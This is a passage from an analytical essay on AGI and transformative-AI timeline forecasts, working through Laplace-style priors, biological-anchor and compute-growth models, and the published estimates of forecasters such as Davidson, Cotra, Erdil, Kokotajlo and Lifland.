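| What counts as a trial | Low chance by 2036 | Central | High |
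|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's final estimate combines the different kinds of trial. He gave each kind an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had given a high chance of AGI by 2020, since it had not arrived. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

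The low end uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaves out the computing version and gives a 20% initial weight to impossibility. For the high end, Davidson used 1/100, gave the research and computing versions 40% weight each, and mostly started the count around 2000, when, by his estimate, computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The start date matters a great deal for anyone who thinks the task was fairly easy. Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance by the end of 2035 if the count starts in 2000.

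Davidson's prior leaves out what AI systems can do, and in 2021 he thought their limitations might rule out AGI for the next five years. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowered his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. If that chance is spread roughly evenly over the remaining 11 years, the nine years from 2027 to 2035 account for a little under 4%.

That is well below 10%, but it comes from a forecast with a very late median. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the report, Davidson's original central curve reaches 10% around 2044 and 50% some time after 2100.

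### Whether Laplace's rule is too generous

Laplace's rule implies that the people at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Those numbers are implausibly high for ambitious research. They also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one trial. If each month is a trial instead, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises to 99%.

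Davidson argued that this early optimism still inflates the forecast. Under Laplace's rule, past failures are the only reason for doubt, but a sensible person would have had doubts from the beginning. He compared using the rule to estimating that a month-old building will last about another month, when most buildings last far longer.

Issawiki's *Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a short note on a personal wiki, disputes the comparison. Someone who knows about other buildings should use that knowledge, but someone who had never seen a building could reasonably guess another month, even though the guess would be wrong. The disagreement is partly about whether other research projects are as informative about AGI as other buildings are about a new one.

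The early optimism also matters less after 70 years of failure. The next table counts calendar years from 1956 and assumes one virtual success, so the chance by the end of 2035 is 9 / (N + 78).

| First-trial probability | Median wait, as judged in 1956 | Chance by end of 2035 | Median wait from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 11% | 71 years |
| 1/20 | 19 years | 9% | 89 years |
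| 1/76 | 75 years | 6% | 145 years |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 5% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 2.4% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 999 years | 0.8% | 1,069 years |

A first-trial probability of 1/20 removes the absurd forecast for 1957 but still gives a 9% chance by 2035. A defender of Laplace can therefore accept Davidson's complaint about the first year and keep a figure of about 10%. A person would get down to 2% or 3% only by also believing that the task looked likely to take about three centuries when the field began. The 1/76 row uses the 75-year median of Davidson's eleven successes without correcting for projects that never succeeded, which his list leaves out.

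Two other choices can lower Laplace's 11% considerably. One is to assume half a virtual success instead of a whole one, which gives a 6% chance by 2035. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior for p, the chance of success per trial. It is separate from Jeffreys' argument about the timescale.

The other choice is to count humanity's earlier attempts to automate its work. Davidson tried starting in 5000 BC, giving less weight to years in which technology advanced slowly, and found the equivalent of 139 modern years before 1956. Adding those to the 70 years since then reduces the chance by 2035 under Laplace's rule to 4%. Davidson's own estimate of the chance by 2036, which used a first-trial probability of 1/300, fell only from 4.2% to 3.1%, because a low starting probability already implies a long wait and extra years without success change it little.

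Each row of the table pairs a low early chance with a distant median. If the median is M years away, the chance within nine years is 9 / (M + 9), which is below 10% only when M is more than 81. A sceptic whose median is 2045 cannot take 2.4% from this table as their chance by 2035, because the median in that row is in the 2390s. By choosing 2045, they have already accepted that evidence about AI moves the median centuries earlier. To keep the early chance low, they need evidence that makes the 2040s much more likely without doing the same for the next nine years.

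### Research that builds on earlier research

Treating each year as an independent draw describes science poorly. AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957 because researchers had 13 more years of work to build on, but in the basic model the yearly chance is highest in the first year.

Davidson tested models in which researchers have to complete several tasks, either in any order or in a fixed one. As in the four-stage forecast, the yearly chance starts very low and rises, but after several decades it slowly declines. To compare these models with the basic model, he gave them the same chance of success in the first 100 years. The chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred. With ten tasks in a fixed order, the yearly chance overtook that of the basic model after about 50 years of research, a point the field has already passed.

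The increase depends on not knowing how many tasks remain, because if only one were left, AGI could arrive at any time. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI when the forecaster knows how many tasks are unfinished, applying Laplace's rule to each after 64 years of failure. One remaining task gave a 20% chance by 2036, two gave 4% and three gave 0.8%. With three tasks the chance by 2120 was still 22%, so knowing that several tasks remain reduces the early chance far more than the later one.

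These low figures rely on the tasks being unrelated. Under that assumption, solving 997 problems out of 1,000 would not change the model's estimate of how difficult the last three are. In practice, a new method or a large increase in computing power could help with several problems at once. The objection can support a very low chance by 2035 only if someone can name at least two missing abilities and explain why progress on one would not help with the others. The record of failure since 1956 does not explain this.

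### Other technologies that nobody has built

If 70 years of failure justify an 11% chance for AI over the next nine years, they should justify the same chance for any other technology that people have pursued for 70 years. An 11% chance is not absurd for fusion power alone, which people have pursued for about that long. But ten such projects would produce 1.1 successes on average in nine years, with a 70% chance of at least one if they were independent, and transformative technologies do not arrive that often.

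Laplace's rule does even worse with new projects, because it gives any newly announced goal a large near-term chance of success. After a single year of failure, the chance of success within the next nine years is 82%, whether the goal is a better battery or a cure for ageing.

Davidson used this problem to set an upper limit on the first-trial probability. With a value of 1/100 and a 1956 start, each of the ten projects has a 5% chance of success in the nine years to 2035, so the expected total is about half a success, close to the most he thought plausible for a decade. He put little trust in the exact numbers because it is hard to say which projects belong on the list.

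He also gave reasons why the method need not assign high probabilities to miracles or the philosopher's stone. People have sought some of these things for many centuries, no serious research field is pursuing them now, and they may well be impossible. General intelligence is known to be possible because humans have it. AI research also had fast-growing resources, which most abandoned ambitions lack.

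A large settlement on Mars is a harder comparison, since it is physically possible and people want to build it. Davidson answered that such a settlement would have visible precursors, and that their absence rules it out for the near future. He suggested forecasting projects of this kind by asking when their precursors will appear. The same question applies to AGI, but answering it requires evidence about actual AI systems, which the prior excludes.

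The objection shows that ignorance alone does not justify 10%. Two people who know equally little about AI can get 11% or 2% depending on which other projects they compare it with. Davidson proposed checking the method against technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but he left that test for future research. It would show how often such ambitions succeed within a few decades, counting those that historians of technology have since forgotten.

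## Compute-based models and the end of fast scaling

Davidson's prior used growth in computing power (compute) only to count attempts at AGI. A compute-based model also estimates how much compute transformative AI would need and when a developer could afford it. Adding these estimates can move the median from centuries away to within a few decades. The model also supports putting a lot of probability on the next few years, because compute has been growing at a pace that probably cannot last.

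### From a requirement to a date

These models measure progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation used to train an AI system with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a quarter of the calculation, effective compute quadruples without any new hardware. Cheaper hardware, higher spending and better algorithms all increase it.

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each quadruple every year, effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that pace, it would take ten years to reach a requirement 12 orders of magnitude above today's level. If effective compute only doubled each year, or grew by 0.3 orders of magnitude, it would take 40 years.

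Nobody knows to within a few orders of magnitude how much compute transformative AI would require. If compute grows at a steady rate, each order of magnitude takes the same number of years, so a bell curve over orders of magnitude becomes a bell curve over years, with no long right tail. If estimates of the requirement are symmetric in orders of magnitude, the forecast is right-skewed only when growth slows.

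### Biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimates the computation needed to train transformative AI from the computation nature used to produce human intelligence. Epoch AI summarised its method in a 2023 literature review. One anchor is the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution performed in producing the brain. Other anchors base the AI model's size on the number of parameters in the brain or genome, then estimate how much training a model of that size would need, which depends on how much processing it must do each time it runs.

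The answers range from 10^24 operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10^52, at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra weighted the anchors to get one distribution for the compute required, then combined it with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, with a median of 2052, and reached 90% only after 2100. Linear interpolation between the 2031 and 2052 figures gives about 18% by 2035.

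The largest training runs have since passed the bottom of that range. In a comment on an essay by Patel for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, about 3,000 times as much. This rules out the lifetime anchor only for algorithms that learn as inefficiently as today's. Greenblatt noted that if an AI matched the best human learners while using about as much compute as a brain, existing compute would be enough for vastly superhuman AI. One large algorithmic discovery could therefore meet the compute requirement without new hardware.

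In 2022, Cotra moved her own forecast earlier, to a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2077. She did so because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would reach it. A straight line between the points in Epoch AI's summary gives about a 32% chance by 2035, or 25% if transformative AI did not arrive by 2026.

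Davidson later built a model with the same kind of requirement, in which AI also speeds up AI research. With his original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and using recent data in his model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Changing the assumed growth rate can therefore move a forecast by a decade even if the requirement stays the same.

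### Patel's argument that the yearly chance will fall

In his June 2025 essay, Patel called AGI timelines "very lognormal" and summed up the odds as "either this decade or bust". He immediately softened "bust" to a lower chance per year. He reasoned that progress over the previous decade had come from training compute growing more than fourfold a year. He thought this could not continue past 2030, because of limits on chips, power and the share of GDP that can go into training. After that, progress would have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easier discoveries.

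Patel was skeptical of very short timelines. He thought current systems could not learn on the job, and he gave even odds that AI would learn as well as a human in any white-collar job by 2032. But his distributions were "super wide", and he thought misaligned superintelligence in 2028 was plausible enough to prepare for.

A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that most of their disagreement concerned this ability. He thinks that once AI can automate coding, algorithmic progress will speed up, and discoveries that seem likely in 2032 could come in the same year as automated coding. If so, algorithms could make up for slower growth in hardware, and the yearly chance might not drop in 2031.

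### A worked example

Suppose the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere from today's effective compute to 18.6 orders of magnitude above it. Suppose also that effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year through 2030 and by 0.3 a year afterwards. The 1.2 figure combines Patel's fourfold annual growth in training compute with an assumed equal gain from algorithms.

By the end of 2030, effective compute has grown by 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 orders of magnitude. The next 15 years add 15 × 0.3 = 4.5, for a total of 9.3. That is half the 18.6-order range, so the median is the end of 2045. By the end of 2035, the total is 4.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 6.3 orders, and the chance of transformative AI is 6.3/18.6, or 34%. If growth were steady and the median were the same, the distribution would be uniform over 38 years, and the chance by the end of 2035 would be 24%.

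The 80% interval runs from mid-2028 to late 2070. The hazard rate climbs to 8% in 2030, then drops to about 2% in 2031. The distribution has a heavy concentration of probability in the early years and a long, thin tail. Patel wanted these features from a log-normal distribution, although this one is not literally log-normal.

If growth stayed at 1.2 orders a year and the range of requirements were the same, the chance by 2035 would be 58% and the median would be in autumn 2034. The slowdown cuts that chance to 34%, but it also delays the median by 11 years, to 2045, so 34% is high for a forecast with such a late median. In the next table, the third column keeps the median at 2045 by changing the width of the range. The last two columns keep the range at 18.6 orders and let the median move.

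| Fast growth ends | Later growth, orders a year | Chance by end of 2035, median kept at 2045 | Chance by end of 2035, range kept | Median, range kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 0.3 | 30% | 24% | end of 2051 |
| End of 2030 | 0.1 | 42% | 28% | end of 2075 |
| End of 2030 | 0.3 | 34% | 34% | end of 2045 |
| End of 2030 | 0.6 | 28% | 42% | mid-2038 |
| End of 2033 | 0.3 | 38% | 48% | end of 2036 |
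| Never | – | 24% | 58% | autumn 2034 |

No row falls below 10%. To get below 10% while keeping the original growth path and the 2045 median, a forecaster has to raise the bottom of the range by more than 5.5 orders of magnitude, which means being certain that about 350,000 times today's effective compute would not be enough. With steady growth and the same median, the forecaster only has to be certain that 1,500 times would not be enough. A sceptic who expects compute growth to slow sharply after 2030 therefore needs to know more about the compute requirement than one who expects steady growth.

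### When growth might slow

Patel asserted the limits on chips, power and spending without estimating each one. Rough arithmetic supports him on spending. Suppose a leading training run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, and each dollar buys 20 times as much compute nine years later. If the compute in a run grew fourfold each year, it would be about 262,000 times larger by the end of 2035, and one run would cost $13 trillion, about a tenth of current world output. The cost would pass $1 trillion in mid-2033, or in spring 2031 if the starting cost were $10 billion. These inputs are invented, but a tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by only about two years.

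Revenue determines how much compute companies can afford. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' annual revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, so either revenue growth slows within a few years or AI takes over most of the economy. The project called this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, but still gave it some weight.

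Recent evidence does not suggest that the slowdown will come sooner. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected one within a year or two. He suspected that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from attempts at tasks. He also suspected that they could not keep this up once it took most of their training compute. But by April 2026, AI coding had progressed faster than he and his colleagues expected. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead wrote that the model's projections of compute and other inputs dated from December, and that he had since come to expect more investment in AI. If more investment only postpones the limit, the table's row for 2033 is a better guide than the row for 2030. This evidence does not show whether chip factories or power supplies will become the limit first.

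### How older and newer forecasts spread their probability

The percentiles in Epoch AI's review show how far the forecasts spread on each side of their medians. The table's last row, from the AI Futures Model, is for an earlier milestone, an AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's human coders. The year in brackets is the year of the forecast or, for the averages, of the review.

| Forecast | Milestone | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
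|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Transformative AI | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Cotra's update (2022) | Transformative AI | 2026 | 2040 | 2077 |
| Epoch AI's average of five models (2023) | Transformative AI or AGI | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Epoch AI's average of five judgement-based forecasts (2023) | Transformative AI or AGI | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project (December 2025) | Automated coder | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |

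Epoch AI's staff averaged five models, giving half the weight to biological anchors and 28% to Davidson's prior. The rest went to models based on past economic transformations, the accumulation of research insights and the simulation of a human brain. Some of these put the median beyond 2100, yet the average reaches 10% in 2032, with a median of 2089. The published average looks slightly high in the early years, since applying the weights to the individual forecasts gives about 6% by 2030 instead of the stated 8%. Even so, linear interpolation between the published points gives about 13% by 2035. The average stays above 10% because biological anchors, which has half the weight, is a fairly fast model.

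The average of the judgement-based forecasts happens to have the same median as the running example. The date by which it gave a 10% chance has already passed. Linear interpolation between its percentiles, after removing the probability up to the end of 2026, gives about a 23% chance of transformative AI by 2035 and a median of around 2050. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI filled in some missing percentiles with fitted curves, which it warned might misrepresent the forecasters' beliefs.

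Lifland's forecast is skewed towards late dates even on a log scale. At the end of 2025, his 10% point was 1.5 years away, his median 6.5 years and his 90% point 59 years. Stretching the same shape to a median of 19 years puts the 10% point in spring 2031. Lifland had adjusted the model's output, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% point from 2062 to 2085, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and underestimate shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened both tails, giving a 9% chance of very dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

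Four months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, in human working time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. Forecasters can be unsure of their own numbers even on the day they state them. In a comment on a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research and a 25% point of mid-2028, then wrote after closer thought that this description of their views had not been very accurate.

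The August 2026 update made the forecasts slightly earlier again, and stated that they assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%. A forecast of what will actually happen has to be lower still, to allow for regulation or a deliberate pause. For example, a 25% chance that such a slowdown delays the milestone past January 2035 would reduce the 80% to 60%.

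### How far medians move

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's and Kokotajlo's past medians for AGI. In July 2022, Lifland's median was about 2050, and he gave about a 20% chance by 2036. By January 2026, his median was January 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020, though the 2030 date was for a "point of no return". It later moved by smaller amounts in both directions, from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then earlier again.

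A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing more evidence. If their median is 2045 but they see a 20% chance that new evidence will move it to 2035 or earlier, they should already give at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2035. They can give less than 10% only if they think such a shift is less than 20% likely, and Lifland made one within four years.

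Some apparent changes in forecasts come from comparing different parts of the distribution. Several news outlets reported that the *AI 2027* team had postponed a confident prediction for 2027, but they were comparing a most likely year with a new median. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that nearly everyone on the team had regarded 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

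### Why disappointing progress would widen the forecast

The AI Futures Project expects that later timelines might bring more uncertainty, partly because it assumes that compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years. When growth is slow, the same uncertainty about how much is needed covers more years.

In the worked example, a forecaster who thinks transformative AI requires two to four more orders of magnitude of effective compute expects it in 1.7 to 3.3 years. If disappointing results convince them that it requires six to eight more, they are still uncertain by a factor of 100, but they now expect it in 8 to almost 15 years. The range of dates widens because effective compute passes through that whole range after 2030, when it grows only a quarter as fast.

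The forecast also changes considerably as years pass without transformative AI. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, 13.8 of the original 18.6 orders of magnitude remain, and growth by the end of 2035 will cover only 1.5 of them. The chance of arrival by then falls from 34% to 11%, and the median moves to the end of 2053. A forecaster can therefore have a wide left tail in 2026 and a barely sufficient one in 2030, having learned only that transformative AI did not arrive in the early years.

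### Whether the model assumes its own early tail

The AI Futures Model and the version published with *AI 2027* allow time horizons to grow superexponentially, meaning each doubling takes less time than the previous one. This assumption can determine the result almost by itself. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so AI reaches any finite time horizon within four years. Ten doublings take 29 months and 20 take 40. If today's time horizon were a thousand times shorter, AI that needed ten doublings would need 20, but it would finish them less than a year later. With exponential growth at a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the delay would be 45 months.

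Critics of the earlier version objected that its early dates hardly depended on what AI could currently do, and that it ignored limits on chips. Lifland agreed that the model gave unreasonable results when it started from a very short time horizon. He still defended giving superexponential growth a substantial chance, and thought that leaving out everything without firm data would also distort the forecast.

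The December 2025 model addressed some of the criticism. It accounted for slower growth in compute and staff, the compute that experiments need, and diminishing returns to research. With every input at its median value, these and other corrections moved the date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. The estimate fell partly because the earlier version had a bug.

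Kokotajlo also tested the model with exponential instead of superexponential growth, which delayed his date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. With exponential growth and the four-month doubling time seen in more recent data, the date was 2030. The median therefore depends heavily on superexponential growth, but an early date is possible without it.

A reader who said he was a physicist argued that even a superintelligent system would have a finite time horizon, and that a horizon of about ten years would already be superhuman, since few engineers do more than ten years of solid coding in a career. Kokotajlo argued that AI will eventually do tasks that humans could not finish in any amount of time, which means an infinite horizon on METR's scale. But he agreed that exponential growth with a lower requirement was a reasonable view. At the time, Lifland estimated the requirement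 at about 125 years. Lowering it to ten removes 3.6 doublings, or 16 months at 4.5 months each. This partly offsets the delay from assuming exponential growth, so the physicist's position is compatible with a fairly early date.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate the requirement, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. With his lower bound of 1.04 for current uplift, the date is spring 2030. The full model still has some acceleration in uplift, but its result depends much less on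 that acceleration.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods estimate the same missing number and then use the same projections of compute and labour, so a mistake in those projections would affect all of them. The authors tried to choose their inputs without looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs. Erdil gave only even odds that a model based on compute captures most of what matters. Accepting those odds weakens the case for a 2028 median much more than the case for 10% by 2035. If a compute-based model gives 34% and receives half the weight, the combined chance is 17% even if every alternative gives zero.

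## What individual forecasters with later medians say

Erdil gave even odds on compute-based models in the written dialogue that Habryka hosted in November 2023. Those odds help explain how one forecast can have both a late median and a large left tail. Few people with late medians publish a 10% or 90% point, so most of the final column below is calculated from their other statements. Each row describes the forecast as of its date.

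| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median | Stated early figure | Stated late figure | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2060 | over 10% by 2036 | about two thirds by 2100 | over 10% by 2036 (stated) |
| Lifland, July 2022 | AGI | about 2050 | about 20% by 2036 | – | about 20% by 2036 (stated) |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 10% by 2026 | 90% by 2077 | 32% (computed) |
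| Erdil, November 2023 | AI could replace 99% of remote jobs | 2063 | 6% by 2027, for AGI | two thirds within 75 years, 80% within 175 | 21–25% (computed) |
| Cotra, November 2023 | AI could replace 99% of remote jobs | 2036 | 20% by 2027, for AGI | – | 48% (computed) |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 | 30% within 10 years | – | 31–32% (computed) |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 10% within 3 years, 20% within 5 | 90% within 100 years | about 41% (computed) |
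| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 10% by 2027, 27% by 2028 | 90% some time after 2050 | 73% (computed) |

Everyone in the table gives at least 10%, but they are not a random sample. They have all spent a long time on the question, and most of them took it up because they thought AI might transform the world fairly soon. Erdil mentions the economist William Nordhaus, who thinks advanced AI could be more than 100 years away, and someone with that view has little reason to work out when the chance will reach 10%.

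### Erdil's two possible worlds in 2023

The three forecasters in the dialogue estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think something like Davidson's later compute model had captured all or most of what mattered. He said he would agree with Cotra if he were sure of such a model, but that his dates would be much later if it was wrong in important ways.

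Those statements nearly determine the probability he gives to early dates. Cotra's median implies a 50% chance by late 2036, and half of that is 25%. Erdil should therefore have given at least 25% by late 2036, or 24% by the end of 2035, even without counting any chance that AI arrives by another route.

The rest of the dialogue implies what Erdil believed about the other half, the case in which compute models are wrong. Cotra put about 15% on a world like Erdil's median one or slower, so on her view AI has roughly an 85% chance of arriving within 40 years. Half of 85% is 42.5%. Erdil's total for 40 years was 50%, which leaves 7.5 points for the case in which compute models are wrong, or a 15% chance within that case. He also gave a one-third chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a one-fifth chance of a wait longer than 175, so by the same subtraction, his median wait in that case was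 between 75 and 175 years.

Erdil's median of 40 years falls between the earlier arrival he would expect if compute models are right and the later one if they are wrong. He told Kokotajlo that he did not expect his median world to be very representative of the outcomes he considered plausible. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030 instead of 3 or 300, Erdil answered that he was mostly giving the odds he would bet at, based on intuition. He thought 300 years was implausible because hardware and the economy would grow enough in that time to make possible many things that look infeasible over the next few decades.

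Because Habryka warned about the tails of the drawn curves, Erdil's stated numbers are the better check on this calculation. A log-normal distribution with a 40-year median matches Erdil's 75-year figure if sigma is 1.46 and his 175-year figure if sigma is 1.75. The resulting probabilities by the end of 2035 are 21% and 25%, close to the mixture's. But both probabilities for the early years are inferred from his figures for later ones, which assumes that he was equally uncertain in both directions.

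Kokotajlo also asked the others for their chance of AGI by 2027, and Cotra said 20% while Erdil said 6%. Half of Cotra's figure is 10%, so Erdil was more sceptical about the first few years than the mixture implies. He may have been using a stricter definition of AGI, or his agreement with Cotra may have been only approximate. If he would have cut her whole curve by the same proportion, the compute half gives 14% by the end of 2035 instead of 24%. The log-normal with a sigma of 1.46 happens to give exactly 6% by the end of 2027, and 21% by the end of 2035.

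Three of those years have nearly passed. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2026, the two log-normal figures fall to 17–19%. The most cautious version of the mixture falls to 10–11%, plus whatever the other routes contribute. Erdil's 2023 view therefore supports a figure above 10%, though only barely on its least generous reading.

Someone who accepts Cotra's 2023 forecast for the case in which compute models are right can give less than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2035 only if they give that case a probability below about 21%. Cotra thought even 50% was too low for that case. She argued that nearly all the past forecasters who came anywhere near to predicting when AI would get interesting had extrapolated compute, and that the hypothesis covers everything from simulating evolution to building agents out of language models.

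Erdil replied that 50% was already high for one class of models in such an uncertain field. He had once thought the amount of computation in evolution was a solid upper limit on what AGI would need. Later he noticed that the argument left out the fact that intelligent observers can exist only where evolution has produced them. Correcting for this turned out to make no practical difference, but he had not known that when he first accepted the argument, and he thought other oversights might matter more.

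### Why the three medians differed

Cotra and Kokotajlo agreed on much of the substance. Kokotajlo thought AGI needed a few orders of magnitude less training compute than Cotra did, and he expected companies to reach it while they could still scale up quickly by spending more on existing chips. Cotra thought this rapid scaling would last three or four years, and she gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers in that time. After that, she expected progress to depend on building data centres and chip factories. She said the difference between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50% was a single bit of evidence, which made it hard to argue about.

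They disagreed more about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the half-joking rule that things take longer than you expect, even when you allow for the rule. Erdil applied it by multiplying the expected wait, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo thought the law applied to plans made of imagined steps, not to extrapolated trends, since nobody halves the slope of a computing-power chart to allow for overoptimism. Multiplying the wait produces the long right tail of a log-normal forecast, while adding a fixed delay to a short forecast leaves most of the probability within the next decade.

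Cotra argued that when the question is whether AI will take four years or longer, doubt about almost any detail favours "longer", because there is so little room for things to go faster. A median 19 years away leaves much more room, so a forecaster who is unsure how hard the remaining problems are also has to allow for them being easier than expected and AI arriving sooner.

Erdil and Cotra both said AI was weak at transfer, the ability to learn something quite unlike the training data from a few examples. Erdil expected this weakness to keep AI from doing most jobs, whereas Cotra thought companies could get around much of it by training systems directly on AI research. She asked him to imagine that a system trained on platform games and visual novels became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour. Erdil said seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards her view.

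Kokotajlo also wrote a six-step scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026, and asked how each step would change the chance of AGI by 2027. By the fourth step, people would treat a continually trained AI as a coworker and AI researchers would reportedly be twice as productive. Kokotajlo's figure would then rise from 50% to 90%, Cotra's from 20% to 75% and Erdil's from 6% to 30%. Erdil went up to 95% at the fifth step, but only because he took its wording to mean that AI was running a laboratory by itself. If AI had automated only the research, he might have stayed near 30%.

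A few years later, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly the fourth step of the scenario, a few months behind schedule. If he was right, Erdil's answers imply that the chance of early arrival has risen a lot since 2023, though Erdil never gave figures for a version of the scenario with delays.

### From a 40-year median to a 20-year median

In 2023 Erdil thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and a single AI company might earn about $30 billion a year within ten years. In an early 2025 review of the dialogue, Greenblatt expected the medal that year. He also calculated that OpenAI would reach about $30 billion in 2026 if its revenue stayed on trend. Erdil agreed that progress had been faster than he expected and moved his median for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30. He did not move it further because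 he thought AI's agency and its coherence over long tasks were improving at about the rate he had expected.

Kokotajlo then asked for Erdil's tenth percentile. *All of Ege Erdil's Comments + Replies* contains no answer from him as of October 2025. With a 30-year median, a constant hazard rate reaches 10% after 4.6 years, and a log-normal forecast as wide as the one he gave in 2023 reaches it after 3.2 to 4.6 years. Either way, his tenth percentile would fall in 2028 or 2029, unless he thought the early years much less likely than those distributions imply.

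In the April 2025 essay that gave a 20-year median, Erdil also gave a 30% chance that remote work would be automated within ten years. A log-normal distribution with a sigma of 1.3 fits that 30% about as well as a constant hazard rate does. The two differ mainly in the distant future. The log-normal's 80% interval runs from the end of 2028 to the 2130s, while the constant hazard rate's runs from spring 2028 to about 2091. If remote work is still not automated by the end of 2026, the log-normal gives a 30% chance that it will be by the end of 2035, compared with 27% for the constant hazard rate.

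Erdil's median moved from 2063 to 2045 in 17 months, while his computed chance by the end of 2035 rose only from between 21% and 25% to just over 31%. This can happen when a forecast combines a fast route with a very slow one. The median can then lie in a range of years that each have little probability, so modest evidence for the fast route can move it by decades.

Some of the other dates attributed to him are for economic growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a forum post about his conversation with Barnett, gives his median for American growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. According to the episode's page, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the two researchers' timelines for key milestones differed by a factor of two or three.

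### Why Erdil expects slower progress but still gives 30%

Erdil expects slower progress than most people in AI because he doubts that automated AI research can get far ahead of the rest of the economy. A researcher's job includes a lot of messy work besides coding. Better algorithms also need experiments as well as ideas, so he expects shortages of compute and data to limit what many automated researchers could achieve. He also expects AI to become slower and more expensive as people give it longer and less tidy tasks. But he calls his arguments against a runaway improvement in software "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that the following decade would include a period of at least a few months in which algorithmic progress runs ten times as fast while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He also thought that remote work would be fully automated within ten years if AI revenue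 kept growing at its existing rate.

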